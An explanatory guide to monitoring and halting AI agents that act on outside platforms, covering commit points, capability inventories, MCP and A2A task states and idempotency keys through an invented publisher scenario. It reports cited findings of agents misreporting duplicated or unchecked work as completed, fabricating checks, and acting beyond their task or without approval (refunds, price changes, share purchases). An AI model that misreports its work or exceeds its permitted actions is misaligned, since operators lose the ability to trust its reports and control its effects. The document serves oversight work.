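# Seeing and stopping AI agents that act on websites and other external services

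## What happens when an AI agent changes a website

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses the next action and other programs carry it out. Many agents act on systems that belong to somebody else. They edit articles in a content management system (the software behind most news sites and company blogs), merge code on a code host or send newsletters, often without a person approving each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in joint guidance, describe a model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, which has privileges to act and does not need continuous human intervention.

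On 20 March 2026, the hosting service WordPress.com began letting agents such as Claude and ChatGPT create, edit and delete content directly on its customers' sites (PPC Land, 2026). For the previous five months, agents could only read content there.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The platform is the external website or service on which the agent acts. An operator can usually switch off its own agent, but doing so may not stop work that the agent has already handed to the platform, because that work runs on computers the operator doesn't control.

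The example used throughout is invented. A publisher runs an agent to correct an outdated product name in 300 articles. The publisher is the operator, and the hosted content management system that runs its site is the platform. The platform passes newsletters to a separate mailing service.

### One edit, from the model to the reader

To correct article 57, the agent first gives the model the article and the instruction. The model then outputs text containing a structured request, called a tool call, with the name of a function, such as "update post", the article's number and the corrected wording. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A single response can contain several tool calls, so the model may output a batch of edits together.

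The request goes next to the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into tool calls and holds its access to outside systems. The harness sends the conversation to the model, executes the tool calls that come back, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all to the model again, repeating this until a response contains no tool calls. If the harness blocks the request for article 57, the article doesn't change, so the harness is the nearest place for an operator to intervene. A person can also approve requests at this point. Anthropic promises on the page for its WordPress.com connector that the user confirms every change. The publisher in the example has approved the whole job once, since confirming 300 changes separately would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

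Operators don't always run this step themselves. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the operator's application receives any record of it. A provider may also host the entire harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a service, in which the loop runs on the provider's infrastructure and a separate log records every event of the session. An operator who presses stop in such a service is sending a request to another company before the website is involved.

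The harness passes the call to the tool. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, defines a tool as a function that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. The tools in the study all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. MCP calls the AI application the host. The host connects to one or more servers, which are small programs that each offer a set of tools. WordPress.com runs the server behind its own connector, but an operator can also write its own server or install one from a third party. With a third-party server, the edit to article 57 passes through software supplied by someone who is neither the operator nor the platform.

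The platform requires a credential with the call, usually an access token that it issued when the operator granted access. The operator decides whether to grant access, and the platform decides what a given credential permits. According to The Next Web (2026), an agent on WordPress.com is limited by the user's role, so an Editor's agent can create and edit posts but can't change site settings, and a Contributor's agent can draft posts but can't publish them. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) also allows a server to vary the list of tools it returns according to the authorisation sent with the request.

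Where an agent's credentials are stored affects what shutting it down accomplishes. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, tokens for MCP tools are stored in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right one and calls the external service. The harness never handles the tokens, a security measure that prevents code written by the model from reading them. Shutting down the harness therefore does not revoke the token, which remains valid in the vault for anything else that can use it.

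According to WordPress's developer reference, a request to update a post identifies the post by number and can set its title, content, date and status ("publish", "future", "draft", "pending" or "private"). These fields are the same whether a person or an agent filled them in. The platform checks the credential before processing the request. On the publisher's site, it acknowledges the edit, places it in a background queue and applies it when its turn comes. The acknowledgement goes back through the tool and the harness to the model, which can request the next edit while article 57 still shows the old name.

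*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes this mismatch in general terms. An operation such as booking a flight is a single step for the caller, but for the provider it is a workflow whose depth the caller cannot know. Similarly, a website that receives the call "Update post 57" may queue the request, write to a database and refresh stored copies of the page, but the operator's software receives one short reply covering all of it.

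The change then reaches the people and systems that depend on the platform. Readers open the corrected article, other sites may copy it, and connected services may start work of their own in response. Subscribers receive email, sometimes as a by-product of an action that doesn't look like sending email. On Ghost, another publishing platform, a scheduled post goes live at the set time and any newsletter attached to it goes out then too, as Ghost's *Scheduling a Post* explains. The platform does this by itself, even if the agent that set the date is no longer running or no longer exists.

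### Effects, and the moment they become final

An effect is a change outside the agent that a tool call causes. Reading article 57 has no effect that matters here, but correcting it does. The number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much change an agent has caused, because a call that the platform refuses has no effect, and a single call that publishes a post with a newsletter attached can send thousands of emails.

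Anyone who wants to stop an effect most needs to know when it becomes final, and researchers define that point differently. *Cordon* (2026), which applies the idea of database transactions to agents, treats a side effect as committed once it is durable or visible from outside, and an external effect as committed when it is dispatched to a service, user or network endpoint. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) places the point where the tool can no longer revoke the effect on its own, such as when an e-mail is handed over for delivery or when the request that captures a payment is sent.

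The two definitions give different results when an agent schedules a post at 09:00 for publication at 12:00. The agent commits at 09:00 under the dispatch definition, but under Khan's test it has not committed as long as the caller can still take the post back. Khan's test is more useful to an operator because it accounts for the three hours in which somebody could act. The commit point is therefore the moment after which the caller can no longer withdraw an effect without outside help.

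An edit commits when the caller can no longer withdraw it without asking the platform to remove it. If the platform lets customers remove items from its background queue, a queued edit commits when the platform applies it. Otherwise, the edit commits when the queue accepts it, even though readers can't see a difference yet. An operator can't tell from its own logs which case applies, so it has to check the platform's documentation or try removing a queued edit.

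Reversing an effect afterwards is different from withdrawing it. The publisher can put the old name back into article 57, but that is a new edit with its own commit point, and people will have read the page in between. Some platforms make reversal easy. The Next Web reports that when an agent deletes posts, pages, comments or media on WordPress.com, they go to a trash folder, from which the user can recover them for 30 days. Categories and tags have no trash folder, so deleting one is permanent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, observes that external side effects often have "no literal undo" because the agent does not own the thing it changed. Even a successful reversal doesn't undo what outsiders have already done in response. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it.

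### The publisher presses stop at 10:00

The agent has been correcting the 300 articles. Earlier in the same run, it also scheduled two posts for 12:00 and started sending a newsletter to 20,000 subscribers. At 10:00, someone at the publisher notices a problem with the corrections and presses stop. The job then stands as follows.

| Part of the job | State at 10:00 | Whose system acts next |
|---|---|---|
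| 120 articles | Carry the agent's correction | None; the change is live |
| 1 article | Edit sent, no reply | Unclear until someone checks the platform |
| 30 articles | Edits wait in the site's background queue | The platform |
| 149 articles | Untouched | The agent, if it is still running |
| 2 posts | Wait for publication at 12:00 | The platform |
| Newsletter to 20,000 subscribers | 8,000 copies sent, 12,000 to go | The mailing service |

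The publisher will want to know how bad this is, and that breaks down into four questions with different answers.

What an agent can do depends on the tools and credentials the publisher gave it, and can go far beyond its task. The WordPress.com connector alone lists more than 60 abilities. Here the agent's job was to correct a product name, but it could also schedule posts and email every subscriber. The publisher could not have learned this from the article counts. The best time to check what an agent can do is before anything has gone wrong.

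The agent has changed 120 articles and caused 8,000 newsletters to go out. It may or may not have changed the article whose edit got no reply. The request could have been lost on the way, or the platform could have applied the edit and the reply got lost. In Trofimov and Novikov's model, the effect either happened or it didn't, and "unknown" describes only the caller's information about it. The harness's record can also lead to overcounting. It contains an acknowledgement for each of the 30 queued edits, so anyone who reads "accepted" as "done" will count 150 changed articles instead of 120.

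Unless someone intervenes, the platform will still apply the 30 queued edits and publish the two posts at noon, and the mailing service will send the remaining 12,000 copies. The edit that received no reply could also still arrive. The agent will edit the 149 untouched articles only if it keeps running.

The publisher can stop the changes to the 149 articles without outside help, because the harness has not yet sent any requests for them. The publisher has until 12:00 to log in to the platform and set the two posts back to drafts, which requires a working login and someone who remembers that the posts exist. It can stop the 30 edits and the 12,000 newsletters only if the platform and the mailing service offer a way to halt work they have accepted, and how many it stops depends on how fast each service gets through that work. The newsletter is the most urgent, because batches cannot be recalled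 once sent, while the publisher has two hours to deal with the posts. For the 8,000 copies already sent, the publisher can only write to those subscribers again.

Ending the agent's process, as many people would expect a stop button to do, settles only the part about the 149 articles. The queue, the publication schedule and the mailing run belong to other systems and can continue without the agent. Even on the operator's side, ending the process may not end the run. Khan found agent frameworks in which a tool's action took effect after the caller had been told of the cancellation. In Anthropic's hosted design, a fresh harness can recover from a crash by reading the session log and resuming from the last event, so a run could also continue after its process is killed if nobody closes the session. A Gulf News opinion piece on AI "kill switches" gives the example of a payment. Stopping the agent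 that sent the instruction may not cancel it, so the business has to find out whether the money is pending, gone or still recoverable. The piece also cites advice from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates that advice to 20 August 2026 and describes it as interim. Those wider measures would make it more certain that the publisher's agent sends nothing new, but they would not remove the edits already in the platform's queue.

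## Capability inventories: what an agent is able to do

A capability inventory lists every effect an agent is able to cause, on which targets and with which credential. It includes everything the model could make the agent do, even things nobody wants done. With an inventory, the publisher could have found out before the run started that its agent was able to email 20,000 subscribers.

Listing each agent's name and purpose is a sensible start, but an entry such as "product-name corrector, web team" doesn't show that the agent can delete posts.

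A list of permissions comes closer, but it can overstate or understate what the agent can do. The publisher's agent logs in as an Editor, a role that may delete posts, but the agent can delete them only if it also has a tool for doing so. The agent has no permissions at the mailing service, yet when it publishes a post with a newsletter attached, that service sends the mail. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a user who allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential with a general permission to send mail, so the mail service will also accept a message to Bob. The inventory should record that this assistant can send anything to anyone, even though the user only allowed one summary to Alice.

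A log shows only what an agent has done so far. An agent that can delete posts but never has leaves the same log as one that can't. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues for containing a system based on the paths that exist in it, because observed behaviour may be a small part of what is possible.

### What an entry contains

Each entry needs eight fields: the action, its target, the credential it uses, whether it reads or writes, whether anyone can reverse it, what it triggers downstream, who owns the entry and how to switch the capability off. Each entry describes one effect, so one tool may need several entries. An agent can use an "update post" tool to correct an article, take it offline or schedule it for noon.

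The publisher's agent needs at least these five:

| Action | Target | Reads or writes | Reversible? | Triggers downstream | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a post | Every post, including drafts | Reads | Nothing to reverse | The harness sends the text to the model | Remove the read tool |
| Correct a post's text | Every post; 300 in this job | Writes | Yes, with a second edit | Other sites may copy the new text | Remove the "update post" tool |
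| Publish or schedule a post | Every post | Writes | Fully, until it goes live | May start a newsletter; connected services react | Have the harness refuse changes to status or date |
| Send a newsletter | 20,000 subscribers | Writes | No, once a batch has gone | The mailing service sends the copies | Disconnect the mailing service from the site |
| Delete a post | Every post | Writes | Yes, while it is in the trash | Links to the post break | Remove the "delete post" tool |

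The other two fields are the same in every row. The credential is the agent's Editor login, and the owner is the managing editor, who has to confirm from time to time that the rows are still accurate. The login doesn't work on the mailing service, which the platform accesses with its own key. The correction job needs only the first two rows. If the publisher had closed off the other three capabilities beforehand, it wouldn't have had to worry about the newsletter or scheduled posts at 10:00.

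Someone also has to read the rows of the inventory together, because capabilities that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can read drafts and send a newsletter about published articles can email an unpublished article to every subscriber. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It argues that a summary that keeps only names, descriptions and risk tags loses the inputs, outputs and side effects needed to reason across skills. Its own summaries therefore record how sensitive each input and output is, where the data came from and who can see the result.

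The target field can also need more than one line. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) distinguishes nine kinds of resource that an agent may affect, including credentials, cloud services, code repositories and physical devices. A coding agent can affect several of them in a single workflow.

### How platforms describe capabilities to agents

An operator can take part of the inventory from the platform. Since version 6.9, WordPress, the open-source software behind WordPress.com, has had a central registry of things a site can do, called abilities. Each ability has a name, a description, a specification of its inputs and outputs, the code that carries it out and a function that checks whether the current user may run it, according to the developer note that introduced this Abilities API (WordPress, 2025). One command prints the list. A tutorial by the hosting company Kinsta shows three entries on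 a fresh WordPress 7.0 site, which return information about the site, the user and the technical environment, and plugins and themes add the rest.

An author can attach three labels to an ability, which WordPress's *PHP reference* defines as follows:

- "Readonly" means that the ability changes nothing.
- "Destructive" means that it may delete or otherwise damage what is there. An ability labelled non-destructive should only add things.
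- "Idempotent" means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, which is useful to know when the first attempt got no reply.

According to the documentation for WordPress's *Abilities API*, an ability is assumed to change data, possibly destroy it, and be unsafe to repeat unless its author states otherwise. The code also accepts an empty value for each label, so software that reads the labels needs a rule for missing ones.

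The reference calls these labels hints, and one of its own examples shows why they can't be taken as guarantees. The example ability overwrites a site setting, which is hardly an additive change, yet its author labelled it non-destructive. It does return the old value, so a careful caller could restore it. Even an accurate label can mislead. Sending an email is correctly labelled non-destructive because it adds a message and destroys nothing, but nobody can take the email back. None of the three labels corresponds to the inventory's reversibility field, and none covers downstream triggers.

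MCP has a similar set of labels, called tool annotations. *Default MCP Server*, a copy of WordPress's documentation for its MCP software, lists four of them for one tool: readOnlyHint, destructiveHint, idempotentHint and openWorldHint. The last indicates whether a tool stays within a known system or may reach the wider world. An operator should treat all four as hints, as their names suggest, because the server's author writes them and the application using the server usually can't inspect the code to check them. An application that skips confirmation for every tool marked read-only is letting the server's author decide which tools run without it. That may be acceptable when the author is the platform itself, but much less so when the operator found the server online.

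Listing an agent's MCP tools isn't enough to build an inventory. WordPress publishes an adapter that offers a site's abilities to agents over MCP. In the default setup, according to WordPress's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026), the agent sees three tools, one each to find, describe and execute abilities. An operator who counts tools will get three no matter how many abilities the site has. The annotations on the execute tool have to cover everything from reading the site's title to deleting its posts.

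The operator therefore has to consult the registry. Running the command on the server gives a fuller list than WordPress's web interface, which leaves out every ability whose author has not opted in to that interface, according to the WordPress reference. Plugins can also register abilities that exist only in the browser, according to daily.dev's *Client-side Abilities API in WordPress 7.0*, a short summary of WordPress's announcement, and the server command would miss those.

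When one agent hands work to another, the operator has even less information. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for such handovers, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent publishes an agent card, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes as a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, provider, version and skills, and explains how to reach it and log in. The card's "capabilities" field covers only protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its progress. The skills are more informative, although Ghumare finds their examples closer to product copy than to documentation.

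A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools. If the publisher's agent passed articles to a translation firm's agent, the publisher could list "hand over an article" in its inventory but would have to ask the firm about everything after that. Outside researchers have a similar problem with agents whose configuration they can't see. *How are AI agents used?* suggests identifying likely impacts and risks by monitoring the tools that agents use.

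### What plugin authors promise

WordPress roles are a blunt way to limit an agent. In the talk *AI Governance & Policy Enforcement for Abilities API*, Singh describes a shop manager who connects an agent to create coupons. When she asks it to get the store ready for a spring sale, it creates coupons, processes refunds and changes prices, because her role permits all three. The logs record the refunds and price changes under her name. The scenario is invented, and Singh's company has its own access-control product to present, but the scenario follows from how the permission check works. WordPress checks the user's permissions, regardless of why she connected the agent.

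WordPress keeps abilities private from agents by default, according to the WordPress page for the adapter package, and making one available to them takes a line of code. Several plugins replace that line with a settings page. Two examples in the WordPress Plugin Directory are *Inhale*, which has a checkbox for each registered ability, and *Enable Abilities for MCP*, which advertises 71 abilities, each with its own switch.

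The WordPress Plugin Directory's page for *Agent Abilities for MCP*, a plugin with 153 abilities, contains the most detailed promises. According to the page, every ability is off until the site's administrator turns it on. The agent acts as a WordPress user whom the administrator chooses, and the plugin rechecks that user's rights on every call. In read-only mode, the plugin doesn't offer the agent any ability that writes, even if the administrator has turned it on.

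These are the developers' own claims, and the changelog gives reasons for caution. Until version 1.4.2, an agent that asked to create a draft post could publish it live and receive a report of success, so an operator who had listed "create a draft" as a harmless capability would have been wrong. Version 1.3.0 fixed a fault that could silently disable the rights check if another copy of the adapter loaded first. The read-only mode relies on other plugins to label their own abilities correctly, so a wrong label could let a write through. Abilities with no "destructive" label now count as destructive, which protects against missing labels but not wrong ones.

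The same page states a limit that belongs in the credential field. One way to connect an agent is an application password, which works across the whole site and is limited only by the user's role. The plugin's switches and log apply only to calls that go through the plugin, so an agent with such a password and another way to send web requests could act outside both. The plugin's other method issues a token that works only at the plugin's own address, so it is the better choice for an operator who wants the inventory to match the switches.

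### Capabilities that resist listing

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with a command shell or a browser. With a shell, it can write and run its own programs, and with a browser, it can click on anything a person could. *How are AI agents used?* identifies general-purpose action tools and unconstrained environments as what most widens an agent's range of action.

Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and sort them into ten kinds of effect. The agent had 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start of the session and the rest only after a search. The shell alone could cause five of the ten kinds, so the agent could still have caused those five with every other tool removed. The other five, which included publishing and messaging a person, needed a credential that the shell did not have. The role of the credential is the useful finding, since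 the exact numbers don't mean much when they come from a single session in which the agent sorted the tools by their descriptions.

An operator can write the entry for a general tool by listing the accounts the tool can reach and counting everything those accounts permit as a capability. If the publisher's agent had a browser signed in as an Editor, removing the "delete post" tool would not stop it from deleting posts, because it could still do so by clicking. Takashita's shell could cause five kinds of effect, including reading stored secrets, so the publisher would also have to check which passwords and keys are stored on the machine. A general tool may also be harder to recognize than a shell. Enable Abilities for MCP has a category called "Code Snippets", and if any ability in it allows an agent to add code that the site then runs, that ability lets the agent do anything the site's own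 code can do.

"Publish" raises a different difficulty. The action is easy to name, but its consequences depend on settings elsewhere, such as those for newsletters and connected services. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" for tools, which state explicitly what resources an operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. They point out that some errors in a contract do more harm than others. Listing an effect that the tool can't produce may block permitted work, whereas omitting one that it can produce may allow unauthorised behaviour.

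WordPress's three labels don't cover what an action triggers, so on a site like the publisher's someone has to fill in the trigger field by hand. They can read the settings for newsletters and connected services, or publish a test post on a copy of the site with a single subscriber and see what arrives. The chain of effects could go on indefinitely, but a workable stopping point is the first one nobody can withdraw, which for the publisher is the email. Once the row records that publishing can send 20,000 emails, knowing what subscribers do next wouldn't change how the publisher guards the action.

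An accurate inventory can go out of date overnight. Suppose the publisher's site ran WordPress and installed plugin updates automatically. A new version of a plugin can register additional abilities, and its author can decide whether agents see them. According to WordPress's *MCP Adapter* documentation, a general "public" flag makes an ability available on the default server unless the author separately excludes it from MCP. The agent's Editor login will pass the permission check for anything an Editor may do. After the update, the agent can do more than it could the day before, but its tool list still shows the same three tools. Updates to WordPress itself could have a similar effect, since WordPress's *What's new for developers* (2026) reported in July on a proposal to build more abilities into the core software.

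In version 7.1, WordPress (2026) added a standard way to filter the registry. Printing the registry after each update and comparing its names with those in the previous copy will catch new ones, but not an existing ability whose behavior has changed. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a tool begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and arguments stay the same.

Version 7.1 also lets one plugin change how another plugin's abilities work. WordPress (2026) describes four filters with which a plugin can alter an ability's input, change the outcome of its permission check, rewrite its result, or return a result in its place before any check runs. WordPress warns that a plugin can use the permission filter to override a denial. The filters also have good uses, such as temporarily disabling an ability, which WordPress demonstrates. Because the filters don't change the ability's registry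 entry, an operator can't rely on the registry alone to learn what an ability does.

A plugin that keeps new abilities off until somebody enables them would prevent the simplest version of this problem. Agent Abilities for MCP claims that its updates never silently widen access. If that holds, the agent can't use an ability added overnight until an administrator has looked at it.

### Whether an incomplete inventory is still useful

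Since a complete list is often out of reach, an operator has to decide whether a partial one is worth the work.

The argument against capability inventories is that a partial list can reassure people who ought to keep looking. Takashita wrote a checker that traces which parts of a program can reach dangerous functions, and tried it on his own note-taking application. The first run reported three such parts. There were actually 11, and the checker missed the others because it did not follow certain kinds of connection between parts of the program. He also says that a network defender may suspect a tool that shows no links, but is likely to believe one that shows two.

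However, compiling even a rough list reveals capabilities that nobody had written down. While mapping a trading application, Takashita found that its monitoring component bought shares on a practice account without approval, although the documentation stated that the AI never did so. If the publisher had had the five rows above at 10:00, someone would have known to contact the mailing service at once, while 12,000 copies were still unsent.

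How useful an incomplete inventory is depends on what the harness does with a call that matches no entry. If it refuses the call, a missing entry only keeps the agent from doing something useful until somebody adds it. If it allows the call, the agent has a capability that nobody is watching. Operators who can enforce the inventory should therefore do so, and for them even an incomplete one is well worth having.

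However, enforcement doesn't prevent the side effects of a permitted call. If publishing also sends a newsletter, a harness that allows "publish" will allow the newsletter too, whether or not the inventory row mentions it. An operator who doesn't know what an action triggers, or what a browser session can reach, should enter "unknown" in the field so that anyone reading the row in an emergency knows to check.

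## The stages of an action and the evidence for each

When the publisher pressed stop at 10:00, one edit had gone out and no reply had come back. Suppose it was the edit to article 121. To find out what happened to it, the publisher needs to know what stages an action can go through and what record each stage leaves.

An external action passes through up to seven stages. The model proposes it by outputting a tool call, and a person or a rule approves it. The harness sends it to the platform. The platform accepts it, which means only that it has agreed to process the request. The action commits when the caller can no longer withdraw it without outside help. The operator confirms it by finding the intended change in the platform's own state. Finally, the action becomes visible to others, such as readers.

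| Stage | Best record | Who writes the record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The tool call in the harness log | The harness | Whether anybody allowed it |
| Approved | The approval, with the wording or job it covers | The harness or an approval tool | Whether the harness sent the same thing |
| Sent | The outgoing request in a gateway log | The gateway | Whether it arrived |
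| Accepted | A receipt with a job number | The platform | Whether the platform has applied the edit |
| Committed | The platform's queue record or edit history | The platform | Whether the article now has the right text |
| Confirmed | The stored article, compared with the intended text | The operator's checking program | Whether readers get the same copy |
| Visible | The public page, opened without logging in | Whoever opens it | Who made the change |

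A gateway is a server that forwards requests from the harness to the platform and can log or block them. In Anthropic's hosted service, the proxy that adds the access token could do this. An operator without a gateway has only the harness log as evidence that a request went out.

The order of the stages can vary. Readers may see a correction before anyone at the publisher has confirmed it. On a platform where customers can't remove queued edits, acceptance and commitment happen at the same time.

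An action can also end early. A reviewer, the harness or the platform may reject it, and the best evidence is the refusal written by whichever of them did so. It may fail, possibly after part of it has gone through. Somebody may cancel it before it commits. If the harness sent it and no reliable result came back, the operator should record its outcome as unknown until somebody finds out what happened.

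### How far to trust each record

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents against six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. The sandbox made some calls fail or arrive late, and a ledger recorded every effect that occurred. In 90% of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed. The final report had a field where agents could list operations whose outcome they considered uncertain. Li chose the faults, so the figure doesn't predict how often agents on real sites will be wrong.

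Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the first error in 95 failed runs. In 25 of them, that error was a fabrication, such as the agent claiming to have looked up or checked something when it had not. This share is approximate, because a language model classified the errors and the study reports no check of its agreement with human raters. A separate text search showed more reliably that a content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The summary at the end of a run may therefore not come from the agent.

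A harness log is better evidence because ordinary software writes it as the calls happen, but it contains only what the harness sent and received. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel, which carries the acknowledgement to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the outside system. A receipt belongs to the response channel, even though the platform wrote it. The paper gives the example of a service that reports success after applying only some of the changes in a request.

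Reading the article itself is evidence about the effect if the check looks at the content. Article 121 exists whether or not the edit worked, so finding it is not enough. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' test tasks, the check passes only if an invoice row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Their check can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because a read soon after a change may return an old copy.

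### What task states leave out

When a job takes too long for a platform to answer at once, both MCP and A2A let the platform return a task instead. In MCP, the server replies to a tool call with a task number, and the client keeps checking the task's status until the task ends. Model Context Protocol (2026) moved this feature from the core protocol to a separate extension in July. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, defines five task states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists nine for A2A.

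| Situation | MCP Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| The server has acknowledged the job | Working | Submitted |
| Work is under way | Working | Working |
| The server needs more information | Input required | Input required |
| The server needs a login | No separate state | Authentication required |
| The job finished without an error | Completed | Completed |
| The job finished with an error | Completed or failed | Failed |
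| The server declined the job | No separate state | Rejected |
| The job stopped before completion | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| The state is indeterminate | No such state | Unspecified |

MCP marks a task as "failed" only for errors in JSON-RPC, the message format it uses. If the tool itself reports an error, the task is still marked "completed". The specification includes an example of a completed task whose result reads "Failed to process request: invalid input". An operator who counts completed tasks as successful edits will therefore count too many.

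None of the states shows which effects have occurred. Suppose the agent had sent its 30 queued edits as a single task. The task would be "working" whether the platform had applied none of them or 29. If the platform stopped after applying 12, the task would be "cancelled", and a cancelled MCP task has no result field to list the 12. The server may attach a progress message to any state, but the message is optional free text.

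A2A leaves slightly more room to report changes, because a remote agent could list the changed articles in a task's artifacts, which hold its results. However, A2A has no dedicated field for such a list, and Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells callers to expect no more updates once they have cancelled a task. The status timestamp doesn't help either, since it shows when the server recorded the status, which may differ from when any effect occurred. The publisher has to read the articles to learn which edits went through.

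Task records can also disappear. An MCP server may delete a task once its stated lifetime has passed and then report it as not found, even though the work was done. The client may delete its own record as soon as it requests cancellation. Operators should configure their clients to keep that record, because the task number is most useful when a job has stopped halfway.

According to Ghumare, A2A includes an "unspecified" state because the data format requires a value for zero, although Google Cloud describes it as "an unknown or indeterminate state". Operators therefore need to track unknown outcomes in their own records.

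### Why a missing reply settles nothing

The harness sent the edit to article 121 and stopped waiting after 30 seconds without a reply. The network may have lost the request or only the reply, but the harness observes the same thing in both cases, so any rule it follows will lead to the same action. Resending the request repeats the edit if only the reply was lost, and not resending leaves the edit undone if the request was lost. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the information about whether the request arrived isn't available on the sender's side.

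An agent that gets no reply can often avoid duplicating a write by checking the platform before it tries again. The stronger models in Li's tests usually checked, and they duplicated 0.5% of writes whose reply was lost. But the check can miss a request that is still in transit or waiting in a queue. In episodes with such delays, the same models duplicated the effect 56% of the time.

Li proves that checking alone cannot remove this risk. Suppose the sender must finish the job within a time *T* of giving up on the reply, even if the original request never arrives. If the request is lost, the sender has to resend it within *T*. Now suppose the request is instead delayed for longer than *T* plus the time a new change takes to show up in reads. Until the sender resends, it reads exactly what it would have read if the request had been lost. It therefore resends, the original arrives later, and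 the platform carries out the action twice.

A sender that knows the longest possible delay can wait that long and then check, but few services publish such a limit. When Li drew delays at random between 40 seconds and two hours, a sender that assumed a one-hour limit got the right result in 84% of episodes. Those episodes took about 50 simulated minutes on average.

An agent can be more likely to duplicate a write when a lookup finds nothing than when it has no way to look. Among writes that weren't safe to repeat, the stronger models in Li's study duplicated 28% to 31% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no lookup, they usually asked the human operator, who could see what had happened.

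*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule for retries. A "not found" result can mean that the action never ran, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet. Sending the request again is justified only if the service guarantees that the repeat can't cause a second effect, or if the sender has proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. The paper counts any other retry as unsupported, even if it turns out well.

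### Idempotency keys and status queries

The usual way to get such a guarantee is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out repeated copies only once. The original and the retry carry the same key, so it doesn't matter which arrives first. When Li let every write in the sandbox take a key, the duplicate rate for delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

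Keys work only if the platform does its part:

- It must accept a key for the operation in question. In Li's sandbox, as in its original form, only billing and one of the social platforms did.
- It must recognise the key while the first copy is still in progress.
- It must remember the key for longer than any retry or delay may take. The simulated service in *RetryBench* promises 24 hours, after which reusing the key protects nothing.
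- It needs a rule for a repeated key with different content. Li's billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects the second request.

The sender has to keep the key constant across retries, which is harder with an agent than with ordinary software. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. But a model writes its request afresh when it retries, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a key computed from the new version may not match the original key. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching to another tool. The harness should therefore create the key once, store it before sending the request, and attach it to every attempt at the same job.

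Leaving the choice of key to the model is risky. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and, in some versions of the prompt, a second, invalid key. Luna recovered safely with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models made no mistakes with either label. The study used four artificial tasks and wording the researchers chose, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

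The other remedy is a status query, which asks the platform what happened to a request. The answer counts as proof only if it comes from the record of the original operation and distinguishes a request that is waiting from one that never ran. The operator must also be able to make the query without having seen the reply to the original request. The server assigns an MCP task number and sends it in the reply, so the operator doesn't get the number if the reply is lost. The July revision also removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols. If the sender chose a key beforehand and the platform lets customers search by it, they can find the request even when the reply is lost.

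### Settling the edit to article 121

The publisher pressed stop because something was wrong with the corrections, so it shouldn't retry the request. If the original request never arrived, sending it again with the same key would apply the edit the publisher is trying to prevent. If it did arrive, the platform might ignore the duplicate without reporting what happened to the original, a possibility that Zhou and Zhang raise. A key makes retrying safe when the operator wants to finish a job, but an operator who has stopped one needs a way to check its status without changing anything.

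If the platform can look up requests by key, one query may be enough. If it can't, the publisher should read article 121 while logged in, since the public page may be a stored copy, and compare the text with the versions from before and after the edit:

- If it matches the new version, the edit took effect. The platform's edit history, if it keeps one, should show whether the agent's account made the change.
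- If it matches the old version, the outcome is still unknown. The edit may be in the queue with the other 30, or the read may have returned an old copy.
- If it matches neither, the platform may have applied part of the edit, or somebody else may have changed the article since.

In the second case, the publisher can look for the edit in the queue, if the platform shows the queue. Otherwise, the publisher has to check the article again later. If the article is still unchanged after the other 30 edits have gone through, that is good evidence that the request never arrived, but only if the platform handles edits in order and the request wasn't delayed on its way there.

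All of this depends on what the harness wrote down. An entry like the following would be enough:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Key | names-121, the same for every attempt | Finds the request on the platform |
| Run and account | Run 8; Editor account number 44 | Tells the agent's edits from a person's |
| Approval | Whole job of 300 articles, managing editor, 08:45 | Shows the authority for the edit |
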